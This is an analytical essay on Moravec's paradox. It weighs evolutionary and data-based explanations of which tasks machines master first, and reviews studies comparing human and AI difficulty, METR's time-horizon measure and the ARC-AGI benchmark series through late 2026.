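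When Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the experiment with colour photographs, the generated networks started with a higher score but did not learn any faster. They had inherited an ability but not a better way of learning, the opposite of what Erdil describes. The brain would need far more compression, and digits are an easy problem, so the experiment shows only that a small genome does not rule out inherited abilities.

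If evolution did store abilities, old skills are harder to build than Erdil's argument implies, because engineers have to recover those abilities as well as the learning method. They may be able to do this with data. Zador suggests that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and learning. On that view, Figure's recordings of human behaviour gave its robots some of the abilities that a child inherits.

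### Low variation mistaken for ease

In 1991, Moravec observed that people fail to appreciate their skill at seeing and moving because all humans and most animals share it. Erdil later made this idea measurable. He argues that long selection leaves people with similar levels of ability, and that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People therefore think chess is harder than language, and language harder than muscle control, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

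From this he draws the rule that the wider the gap between the median person and the best performers after equal training, the earlier machines will take over the task. He treats it as one signal among many.

Studies of animals give mixed support to the idea that selection removes variation. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* explains that, in theory, selection quickly spreads the best gene variants through a population, which should leave little inherited variation in traits that closely affect survival and reproduction. In wild female red deer, heritability (the share of the differences between individuals that comes from their genes) was zero for lifespan and number of offspring and much higher for leg length.

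But heritability can be low either because genes vary little or because circumstances vary a lot. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that when biologists measure genetic variation relative to a trait's average, they typically find more of it in traits closely tied to fitness, and cannot fully explain why. Erdil's rule compares levels of performance, so this measure suits it better than heritability does. But having offspring depends on many abilities, so it may vary more than any one of them.

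Surgery is a more direct problem for Erdil's rule. Erdil expects it to resist automation because it demands dexterity, but under the rule, a wide gap between equally trained surgeons is a reason to expect machines early. *Decoding surgical skill* reports that surgeons' performance varies substantially despite consistent training. *Variation in Surgeon Proficiency Scores and Association With Digit Replantation Outcomes* cites research on weight-loss surgeons in which technical skill accounted for 26% of the variation in complications.

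Surgery also shows that Erdil's rule needs a measure of performance. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* summarises a 2013 study of gastric bypass operations. The less skilled surgeons had complications in 14.5% of operations and the more skilled in 5.2%, a ratio of nearly three. Their death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, a ratio of about five, and their operating times were 137 and 98 minutes, a ratio of 1.4. Counting operations without complications, instead of those with them, gives a ratio of 1.1. Comparing how much surgeons and chess players vary therefore requires choosing a measure, which Erdil's rule does not specify.

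### Erdil's forecasts in 2026

Erdil expected machines to partly or fully take over abstract reasoning in mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management before they could do the jobs of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

The Erdős and Riemann results of 2026 show that mathematics has gone as he predicted. He thought the only obstacle was a shortage of good data, which companies could overcome by paying people to produce examples and by generating more. A person chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but the forecast required only partial automation.

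The Riemann proof is also evidence about software. A programmer who wrote a thousand lines of Lean every day would need more than 46 years to write its 17 million lines. But Lean can check every step of a proof, whereas customers of ordinary software often can't say exactly what they want. Finding that out is part of an engineer's job, and the proof is no evidence that AI can do it.

How far the mathematical results apply to AI research depends on how much of that research is abstract reasoning, the only part Erdil's forecast covered. Researchers also have to run experiments to test their ideas. In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". He and Erdil could both be right, because machines can take over the abstract part of a job without replacing the expert.

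Erdil's forecast about art was less daring than it looks. Programs that generated pictures from written descriptions were already widely used in 2024. The forecast also excluded art for which the audience wants a human artist, so a defender could dismiss almost any artist who still has work as an exception.

His forecast about management is nearly as hard to test. He expected AI to make managers much more productive, but he thought people would keep the jobs for social and legal reasons. People still run companies in 2026, which fits his forecast but also fits the view that AI is bad at management.

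Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) warns against relying on benchmarks of job tasks to settle the uncertain cases. Its example is GDPval, for which OpenAI had hundreds of experts help build realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI considers even this approach fundamentally flawed for predicting when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

The predictions about the late group have held up so far. Robots still often fail to finish tidying a home, so they are not ready to repair its pipes. Driving fits less well. Erdil expected any job that demands a lot of perception and movement to be difficult to automate, and driving depends heavily on perception, yet Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that self-driving cars were already much safer than human drivers. Erdil could answer that dexterity is the real obstacle, since a car needs only steering, acceleration and braking. That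 would be a narrower theory than the one he proposed, because natural selection acted on perception as well as dexterity.

### Reasoning in closed and open domains

Narayanan's main objection to the evolutionary story starts from Moravec's own description of reasoning as a thin layer that works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. If that description is right, Narayanan argues, abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without that support.

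Narayanan thinks early successes made reasoning look easier for machines than it is. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. These programs worked only in closed domains, where people can specify all the rules and check the results. In open domains such as law, reasoning depends on common sense, which believers in the paradox usually count as hard for machines.

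This is a fair account of symbolic programs. Moravec complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. But the results of 2026 count against the idea that reasoning is inseparable from older skills. OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's conjecture without growing up in a body or learning to walk. Some of the older knowledge may have reached it through text written by people with bodies. If so, a machine can still acquire the support that reasoning needs without repeating the evolution of animals.

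It is harder to say whether those results came from an open domain. Checking a proof is a closed task, because the rules of proof are fixed and software can apply them. But there are no such rules for choosing which approach to try, and people had been looking for an approach that would prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Narayanan warned against generalising from chess to open-ended work such as scientific research. The results in mathematics show that AI can succeed at research when the answer can be checked, even if the method isn't specified. His warning still applies to law, where nobody can check an argument the way Lean checks a proof.

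### Explanations that do not need evolution

Narayanan suggests that automatic checking explains much of the pattern. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and immediately learn who won each, but a program cannot write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good. This explanation predicts early success wherever a machine can easily check its own attempts, however old the skill is. He also suggests that AI cannot quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning, because the world's medical knowledge limits both AI and doctors.

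Another possible explanation is that there is plenty of recorded data for language but little for movement. On this view, machines will gain a skill once people have recorded enough examples of it, and evolution matters only because people don't write down how to do things that everyone can already do.

A third explanation is that people can recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and argued that it limits automation, because programmers cannot write rules that nobody can state. This tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to networks that learn from examples. Strong Go players cannot fully explain their intuitions, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.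 Tacit knowledge should now limit automation most where experts can neither explain what they do nor supply recorded examples of it.

These explanations often make the same predictions, so the usual examples do little to distinguish them. The table shows what the simple form of each explanation, taken alone, predicts for four tasks.

| Task | Evolution | Recorded data | Automatic checking | Tacit knowledge |
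|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing household plumbing | late | late | late | late |
| Proving an open conjecture | early | late | early | late |
| Writing a legal argument | early | early | late | late |
| Walking on flat ground | late | late | early | late |

The example of plumbing doesn't help us choose between these explanations. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the explanations based on evolution and automatic checking better than those based on scarce data and tacit knowledge, because there are few research-level proofs to train on and mathematicians cannot fully explain how they find an approach.

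Walking is an old skill, but a program can practise it easily because a simulator can measure how far a robot has walked and whether it has fallen. In 2018, Ossmy and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots by rewarding distance and penalising falls, and the robots walked well enough to play football. Teams trained on the varied paths of real infants consistently beat teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares. These robots came eight years before the Riemann proof, although walking is by far the older skill. The comparison is not entirely fair to the evolutionary explanation, because the training adjusted only 25 settings of a walking program that engineers had already written, and a simulated pitch is much simpler than a room full of toys.

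Legal argument is the most useful remaining test, because humans developed the skill recently and there are plenty of written examples, but there is no automatic way to check whether an argument is good. If AI becomes as good at it as at mathematics, automatic checking matters less than Narayanan suggests.

### Schaal's index of work tasks

The economist Jacob Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to apply these ideas to the whole US labour market. He took more than 19,000 descriptions of work tasks, covering over 900 occupations, from a Department of Labor database called O*NET. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored each task from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

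- how much performance varies between equally trained workers
- how much digital data exists
- how little tacit knowledge the task needs
- how small an advantage the human brain has, for example because the task involves no physical handling

Schaal averaged each task's scores across the four factors and the three models, so a task with factor scores of 2, 2, 1 and 2 would get 1.75. He then scored each occupation by averaging its task scores, counting core tasks twice.

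Management, science and technical jobs ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The five most exposed occupations included online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers, while the least exposed included riggers, power-line repairers and quarry workers. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

Tasks that looked easy to automate on the other three factors tended to look hard on tacit knowledge, a conflict that the overall average hides. Higher-paid workers had more tacit knowledge, so how exposed a senior manager appears depends partly on the choice to weight the factors equally. Schaal acknowledges that he could have chosen other weights. He thinks tacit knowledge may explain why AI seems to affect junior workers first. He cites one study in which employment of early-career workers fell by 13%, in relative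 terms, in the most exposed occupations, and another in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22%.

To check his scores, Schaal compared them with an earlier index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had estimated which tasks GPT-4 could help people finish in half the time. The correlation was 0.72, so each index accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Schaal regards this as validation because the two sets of instructions were completely different. But Eloundou and colleagues had also used a language model as a scorer, so some of the agreement may come from similarities in how language models score tasks. This is less worrying because they found that GPT-4's ratings were similar to those of human raters, though Schaal did not have people check his own scores.

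His three scorers did not always agree, with correlations between them ranging from 0.60 to 0.81. Google's model returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks, and it rated nearly every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed. This may be why pharmacy technicians are among the five most exposed occupations.

A more basic problem is that Schaal told the models what the theory predicts. He wrote in the instructions that high variation suggests a task that evolution has not optimised and that may be easier to systematise. His examples were debugging software, for a task with abundant data, and repairing plumbing, for one where the brain has a large advantage. Schaal concedes that the examples may have influenced the scores for software engineering, but he still counts the match between his ranking and Erdil's forecasts as support for the theory. This support is very weak because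 the models would probably have produced much the same ranking even if the theory were false.

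## Whether difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines

A fairer test than Schaal's would compare how people and machines perform on the same tasks. Moravec's paradox then becomes a claim about a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements move together. If the paradox holds as a general rule, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines should be negatively correlated. A correlation near zero would mean that difficulty for people does not help predict difficulty for machines, and a positive one would mean that mostly the same tasks are hard for both.

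The claim that difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks, people and machines it covers, and how to measure difficulty. Success rates are a good measure of how hard a puzzle is for people, but a poor measure for picking up a cup, because nearly every adult succeeds. Moravec's ordering thesis is about when machines first gain an ability, whereas most studies measure how often particular machines succeed now. Such studies can test the paradox as a description of current machines, but they are weaker tests of it as a forecast.

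### The selection argument

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan says that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true only because of which tasks AI researchers talk about. He sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | playing football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

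Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe every day, and these get little attention. Predicting hit songs also gets little attention, because there is essentially no progress to report. Football interests researchers because people show that the skill is possible, and web search interests them because it is useful. Anyone who thinks only of the interesting tasks will therefore see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines.

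An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, of which 150 are easy for both people and machines, 150 are hard for both, 50 are easy only for people and 50 are easy only for machines. When the two matching groups are the same size, *a*, and the two mixed groups are the same size, *b*, the correlation is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*):

(150 − 50) / (150 + 50) = +0.5

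Now suppose that researchers discuss all the mixed tasks but only a tenth of the others, which leaves 15 in each matching group:

(15 − 50) / (15 + 50) ≈ −0.54

For the same tasks and machines, the correlation changes from moderately positive to moderately negative once researchers ignore more than two-thirds of the matching tasks.

In his subtitle, Narayanan calls the paradox "neither true nor useful", but the selection argument shows only that the usual examples can't establish the paradox, not that it is false. He gives examples for each group of tasks but no counts. If tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, really do outnumber tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, then the correlation is negative even without selection.

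Counting tasks would not settle the matter either, because Narayanan says there are endless tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and endless tasks that are hard for both. Anyone can create another easy one by changing the numbers in a simple sum, and another hard one by asking for next year's hit songs in a different country. Adding enough of both kinds can push the correlation as close to +1 as they like. The correlation over "all tasks" therefore has no definite value until someone decides how much each task should count. One reasonable choice is to weight tasks by the hours people spend on them at work. The labour-market database that Schaal used would be a good place to start, but he asked language models to judge its tasks and did not test any machine on them.

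A weaker version of the paradox holds even if its examples were chosen selectively. Some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, and others are the reverse. These examples refute the natural assumption that a machine able to do something people find very hard must also be able to do something they find easy.

Tasks also move between groups. The Riemann hypothesis was hard for both people and machines until November 2026, when a machine helped to prove it. When a machine solves a problem that had defeated people, the problem moves from a group that researchers rarely discuss to one they discuss constantly. These moves give the paradox new examples even if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are positively correlated overall.

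### People and language models on the same tests

Several studies have tested people and language models on the same material. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the same instructions as human annotators. The 19 tasks, counting each language separately, had 20 to 50 items each and included labelling the emotion in a message, ordering documents by relevance and rating how similar two sentences were. The rank correlation between people and the average model, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.52. For individual models it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

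This is the opposite of what the paradox predicts, but part of the correlation may come from bad answer keys. In the emotion task, people matched the key only 45.8% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only about half the messages. One message, from someone who felt cheated because a partner spent hours a day gaming, was labeled as joy. A key with errors like this makes a task look hard for both people and models. Both scored lowest on the emotion task, and without it the correlation falls to 0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. The study also used few annotators, all of them co-authors with experience in language technology.

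Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models in one task, marking schoolchildren's short written answers. He combined 890 results from studies in which models marked answers to the same ten questions. He measured difficulty for people by how closely human markers agreed with each other, and difficulty for models by how closely they agreed with the human markers. The estimated effect of one on the other was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

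Hardy suggests that human markers disagree when a question or its marking scheme is ambiguous, while models have trouble with children's spelling and small changes of wording. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 890 results make it look. Difficulty for people varies only between questions, and there were only ten questions, so the data cannot rule out a modest positive or negative relation with difficulty for models.

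The clearest positive result comes from Dutch word puzzles. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles that each give three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, "football coach", "alcoholic drink" and "profession" are the clues to *advocaat*, which is a coach's surname and the Dutch word for both a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles and got 54% right on average. The table shows how often three of the models solved a puzzle, grouped by how many of the three people had solved it.

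| People who solved it | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

All 27 models and settings in the study did better on the puzzles that everyone solved than on those that nobody solved, partly because people and models both do better when the answer is a common word. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved most of the puzzles that none of the three people solved. Difficulty for people therefore helped predict which puzzles the model was more likely to get wrong, but not the limit of what it could solve.

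People and models can share a specific weakness. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested sentences that lead readers towards a wrong interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Many people say yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, although the sentence does not state that he did. People answered only 37% of such questions correctly, compared with 95% of simple questions about the same sentences. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 78%.

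The six sentence types in the experiment ranked in much the same order of difficulty for people and models. On individual sentences, larger models resembled people more closely than smaller ones did. The resemblance is surprising because people saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, while the models received the whole sentence at once. In 2025, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* extended the comparison to other confusing structures. It reports that OpenAI's o4-mini matched human difficulty most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.929.

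Difficulty for people and difficulty for models match less closely on other language tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but models missed each word 98% of the time. Language models handle text in chunks that often contain several letters, which may be why doubled consonants cause trouble. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to match more closely between models than between any model and people.

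*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares people with four models on 18 problems, using two styles of prompt. Only one of the eight combinations of model and prompt had a statistically significant correlation (0.53) with people's results. If the eight comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one correlation that strong almost one time in five.

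A 2024 study in Nature by Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that questions that were easy for people also tended to be easy for language models. But the larger models of the time made some errors on even the easiest questions, so a model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easier one. Zhou and colleagues later developed 18 scales that rate a question's demands on particular abilities and kinds of knowledge, and used them to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Because each question is rated on several scales instead of given a single level of difficulty, the predictions can differ for two questions that people find equally hard.

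### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of AI progress assumes that difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to finish a task, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt it. It fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the point on the curve where that chance is 50%. In simplified form:

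chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at a task that takes a person 15 minutes and a 20% chance at one that takes four hours. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. An agent with a one-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

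METR's original study covered 170 tasks and 13 models, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. GPT-2 (2019) finished nothing that took a person more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months in 2024. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks in November 2026 that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

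The curve fits some lengths of task much better than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but tasks that took a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

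The mix of tasks may explain some of the fit between human time and machine success. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of times. One set had 66 single-step tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, and another had problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours. The short and long tasks therefore differed in kind as well as length, and success could fall from one set to the next even if human time did not predict success within any set.

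The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

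Software tasks that take people much longer are still usually harder for AI agents, which is the reverse of what Moravec's paradox would predict if applied within software. It is less clear that tasks that take people an hour are equally difficult for machines across different kinds of work. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

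### Within one kind of task and between kinds

Both Moravec and METR could be right if difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines within one kind of task but not between kinds. The following success rates are invented to show how this could happen:

| Task | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maths problem | 40% | 95% |
| Medium maths problem | 25% | 90% |
| Harder maths problem | 10% | 80% |
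| Easier household chore | 99% | 60% |
| Medium household chore | 95% | 40% |
| Harder household chore | 90% | 20% |

Among the maths problems, the ones that are harder for people are also harder for the machine, and the same is true among the chores, so the rank correlation within each group is +1. But people are better at every chore than at any maths problem, and the reverse is true of the machine, so the rank correlation over all six tasks is −0.54. (The match with the figure in the selection example is a coincidence.) Someone could use people's difficulty with each maths problem to predict which ones would be harder for the machine, but would be badly wrong to conclude from people's ease with the chores that the machine could do them.

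OpenAI's measurements of its own coding agents suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied much more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents may have done better at monitoring partly because those tasks are shorter, but checking this would require success rates for each kind of work at each length.

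The strongest evidence against the pattern comes from *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which compared models that handle both text and images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tests covered maths, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes. Tests that were harder for children were generally harder for models too, especially the larger models. Within each test, the correlations between how hard questions were for children and for models were mostly positive but small. For example, compared with the models, children did relatively well at addition and relatively badly at fractions.

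In this study, then, difficulty for people predicted difficulty for models better between kinds of task than within them, the reverse of the invented example. But there were only six kinds of task, and one of them, mental rotation, fitted badly. Every model scored roughly at chance on it, which was one of the main reasons models matched children less closely than one group of children matched another. Two of the commercial models also got every maths question in the comparison right, so no correlation within maths could be calculated for them. As models approach perfect scores on a kind of task, they make fewer errors that difficulty for people could predict.

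HUME doesn't clearly support the pattern either. Calculated from its published scores, the rank correlation between people and the average model is about 0.61 for the seven classification tasks, 0.37 for the six ranking tasks and 0.43 for the six similarity tasks. These figures are close to the overall 0.52, and each rests on too few tasks to be reliable. The Dutch puzzles and METR's software tasks show a relation within one kind of task, but Hardy found none in marking. It would therefore be too strong to claim as a general rule that difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines well within one kind of task.

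None of these studies includes a physical task, which is a larger gap in the evidence about differences between kinds of task. They compare one test on a screen with another, whereas Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement. The contrast between proving theorems and tidying a room suggests that difficulty for people is a poor predictor of difficulty for machines when comparing those two kinds of task, but it is the sort of striking example that Narayanan warns about. A proper test would choose tasks of both kinds, regardless of whether they interest AI researchers, and record how people and machines did on each one. For household chores, it would also need to record people's time or effort, since almost any adult can fold a towel.

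## Tests made of tasks that are easy for people

Some test-writers deliberately look only for tasks that almost anyone can do and that the best current machines fail. A fair comparison of people and machines has to avoid choosing tasks this way. Such a test can't show how common these tasks are, but it can show whether any are left.

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the best-known tests of this kind, has proposed a related criterion for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In December 2024, he wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 model had just done very well on his test, ARC-AGI. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes his warning from the same announcement that ARC-AGI is "not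 an acid test for AGI". Passing one test does not meet his criterion, which covers every such test that anyone could write.

One example can refute the claim that no such task exists, but no amount of testing can prove it. If test-writers stop finding suitable tasks, that is some evidence that few are left, but they may have run out of ideas. The evidence is stronger if many people looked and their ideas were varied.

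Meeting the criterion would not show that people and machines have equal abilities either. It ignores tasks that people find hard but manage, such as running a hospital, so a machine that cannot do them could still meet it. It also ignores everything machines do better than people. Chollet's wording does not specify how many people must succeed for a task to count as easy, or how often a machine must fail for the task to count as hard. Test-writers have had to set these thresholds themselves, and have changed them as machines improved.

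### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." People see at once that "it" is the trophy, and that if the last word were "small", "it" would be the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in 1972. Levesque and his co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, looked for sentences that a machine could not interpret correctly using simple statistics about words. They thought it would need common-sense knowledge of things like trophies and suitcases.

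In a 2016 contest with similar questions, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on thousands of similar questions got about 90%, close to the human score. Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues later wrote that machines had passed the test without acquiring common sense, since the same models still failed other simple questions that require it. A correct answer to a Winograd schema is good evidence of common sense in a person, who has no other practical way to answer it, but not in a machine that has another way.

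### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet tried to rule out other ways of reaching the answer by making every task new. Each puzzle in his first test, published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to another grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity were pulling them, or removing everything except the largest shape. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old puzzles should not help. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols and rely only on ideas that people grasp in early childhood, such as that an object stays in one piece when it moves.

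People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests. In a 2020 competition, the best program solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped very little. Models that reason at length before answering did far better, and one of them, o3, reached 87.5% at its most expensive setting in December 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% by July 2026.

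A machine can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without general reasoning or knowledge of the world, much as language models did well on Winograd schemas without common sense. Cognizant trained a network on ARC puzzles and nothing else. The network had 75 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than language models typically have, and it solved about 76% of a public set of puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip.

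In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but uses rules that combine several steps. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve all of them, and an average puzzle took about five minutes. Models scored only a few per cent at first. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6%, and seven months later Opus 5 had reached 90.4%. The foundation also holds a yearly competition for programs that run offline, which the 2025 winner won with 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% that year and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, got 91.25%.

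### ARC-AGI-3

By July 2026, the first two versions of ARC-AGI were nearly useless for finding what the best models could not do, but the third still worked. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both earlier versions and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which had come out in March. Tasks that were easy for people but hard for the best models were not running out, despite the high scores on the earlier versions.

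ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. The first level of each game is a very easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't matter.

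The score depends on how many actions a machine needs compared with a person. Ten members of the public try each game, and the standard for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finish it. If that number is *h* and the machine needs *a* actions, then, apart from a cap on the credit for beating people:

score for a level = (*h* / *a*)²

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the standard gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the tutorial level contributes one-fifteenth of the score. A machine that matched people on every tutorial level and finished nothing else would get 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5%.

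Scores then rose quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Because the test deducts points for inefficiency, a model could finish every level and still score 62.7% if it used about 26% more actions than the standard on each. In the results the foundation released on 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

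All these scores come from a standard setup, in which a model can keep notes between moves but loses the rest of its reasoning. The foundation also tests some models with an adapter that preserves the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. With an adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

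Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the setup for the higher score. The setup explains the difference between the two scores, but the model still had to work out the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software that was built for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. This distinction is useful because software built for the test may help with one game and not another. In an early experiment, one such program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it.

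The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all the same way. The adapter is fairer for comparing machines with people, since human players also remember their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, the best models have caught up with people at these games. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% was expensive, at about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The score counts only actions in the game, not the amount of reasoning behind them.

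### How long the gaps lasted

| Version | Released | Time people need | Best early machine score | Time until a machine passed 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 30 seconds | about 20% | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 5 minutes | a few per cent | at most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | up to about 20 minutes | 0.5% | under 6 months, with an adapter |

Each version lasted much less time than the one before, although no model had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup by early December 2026. AI was improving faster, but companies were also paying more attention to the tests. During 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to report ARC scores for their models, which gave them a reason to train for the puzzles.

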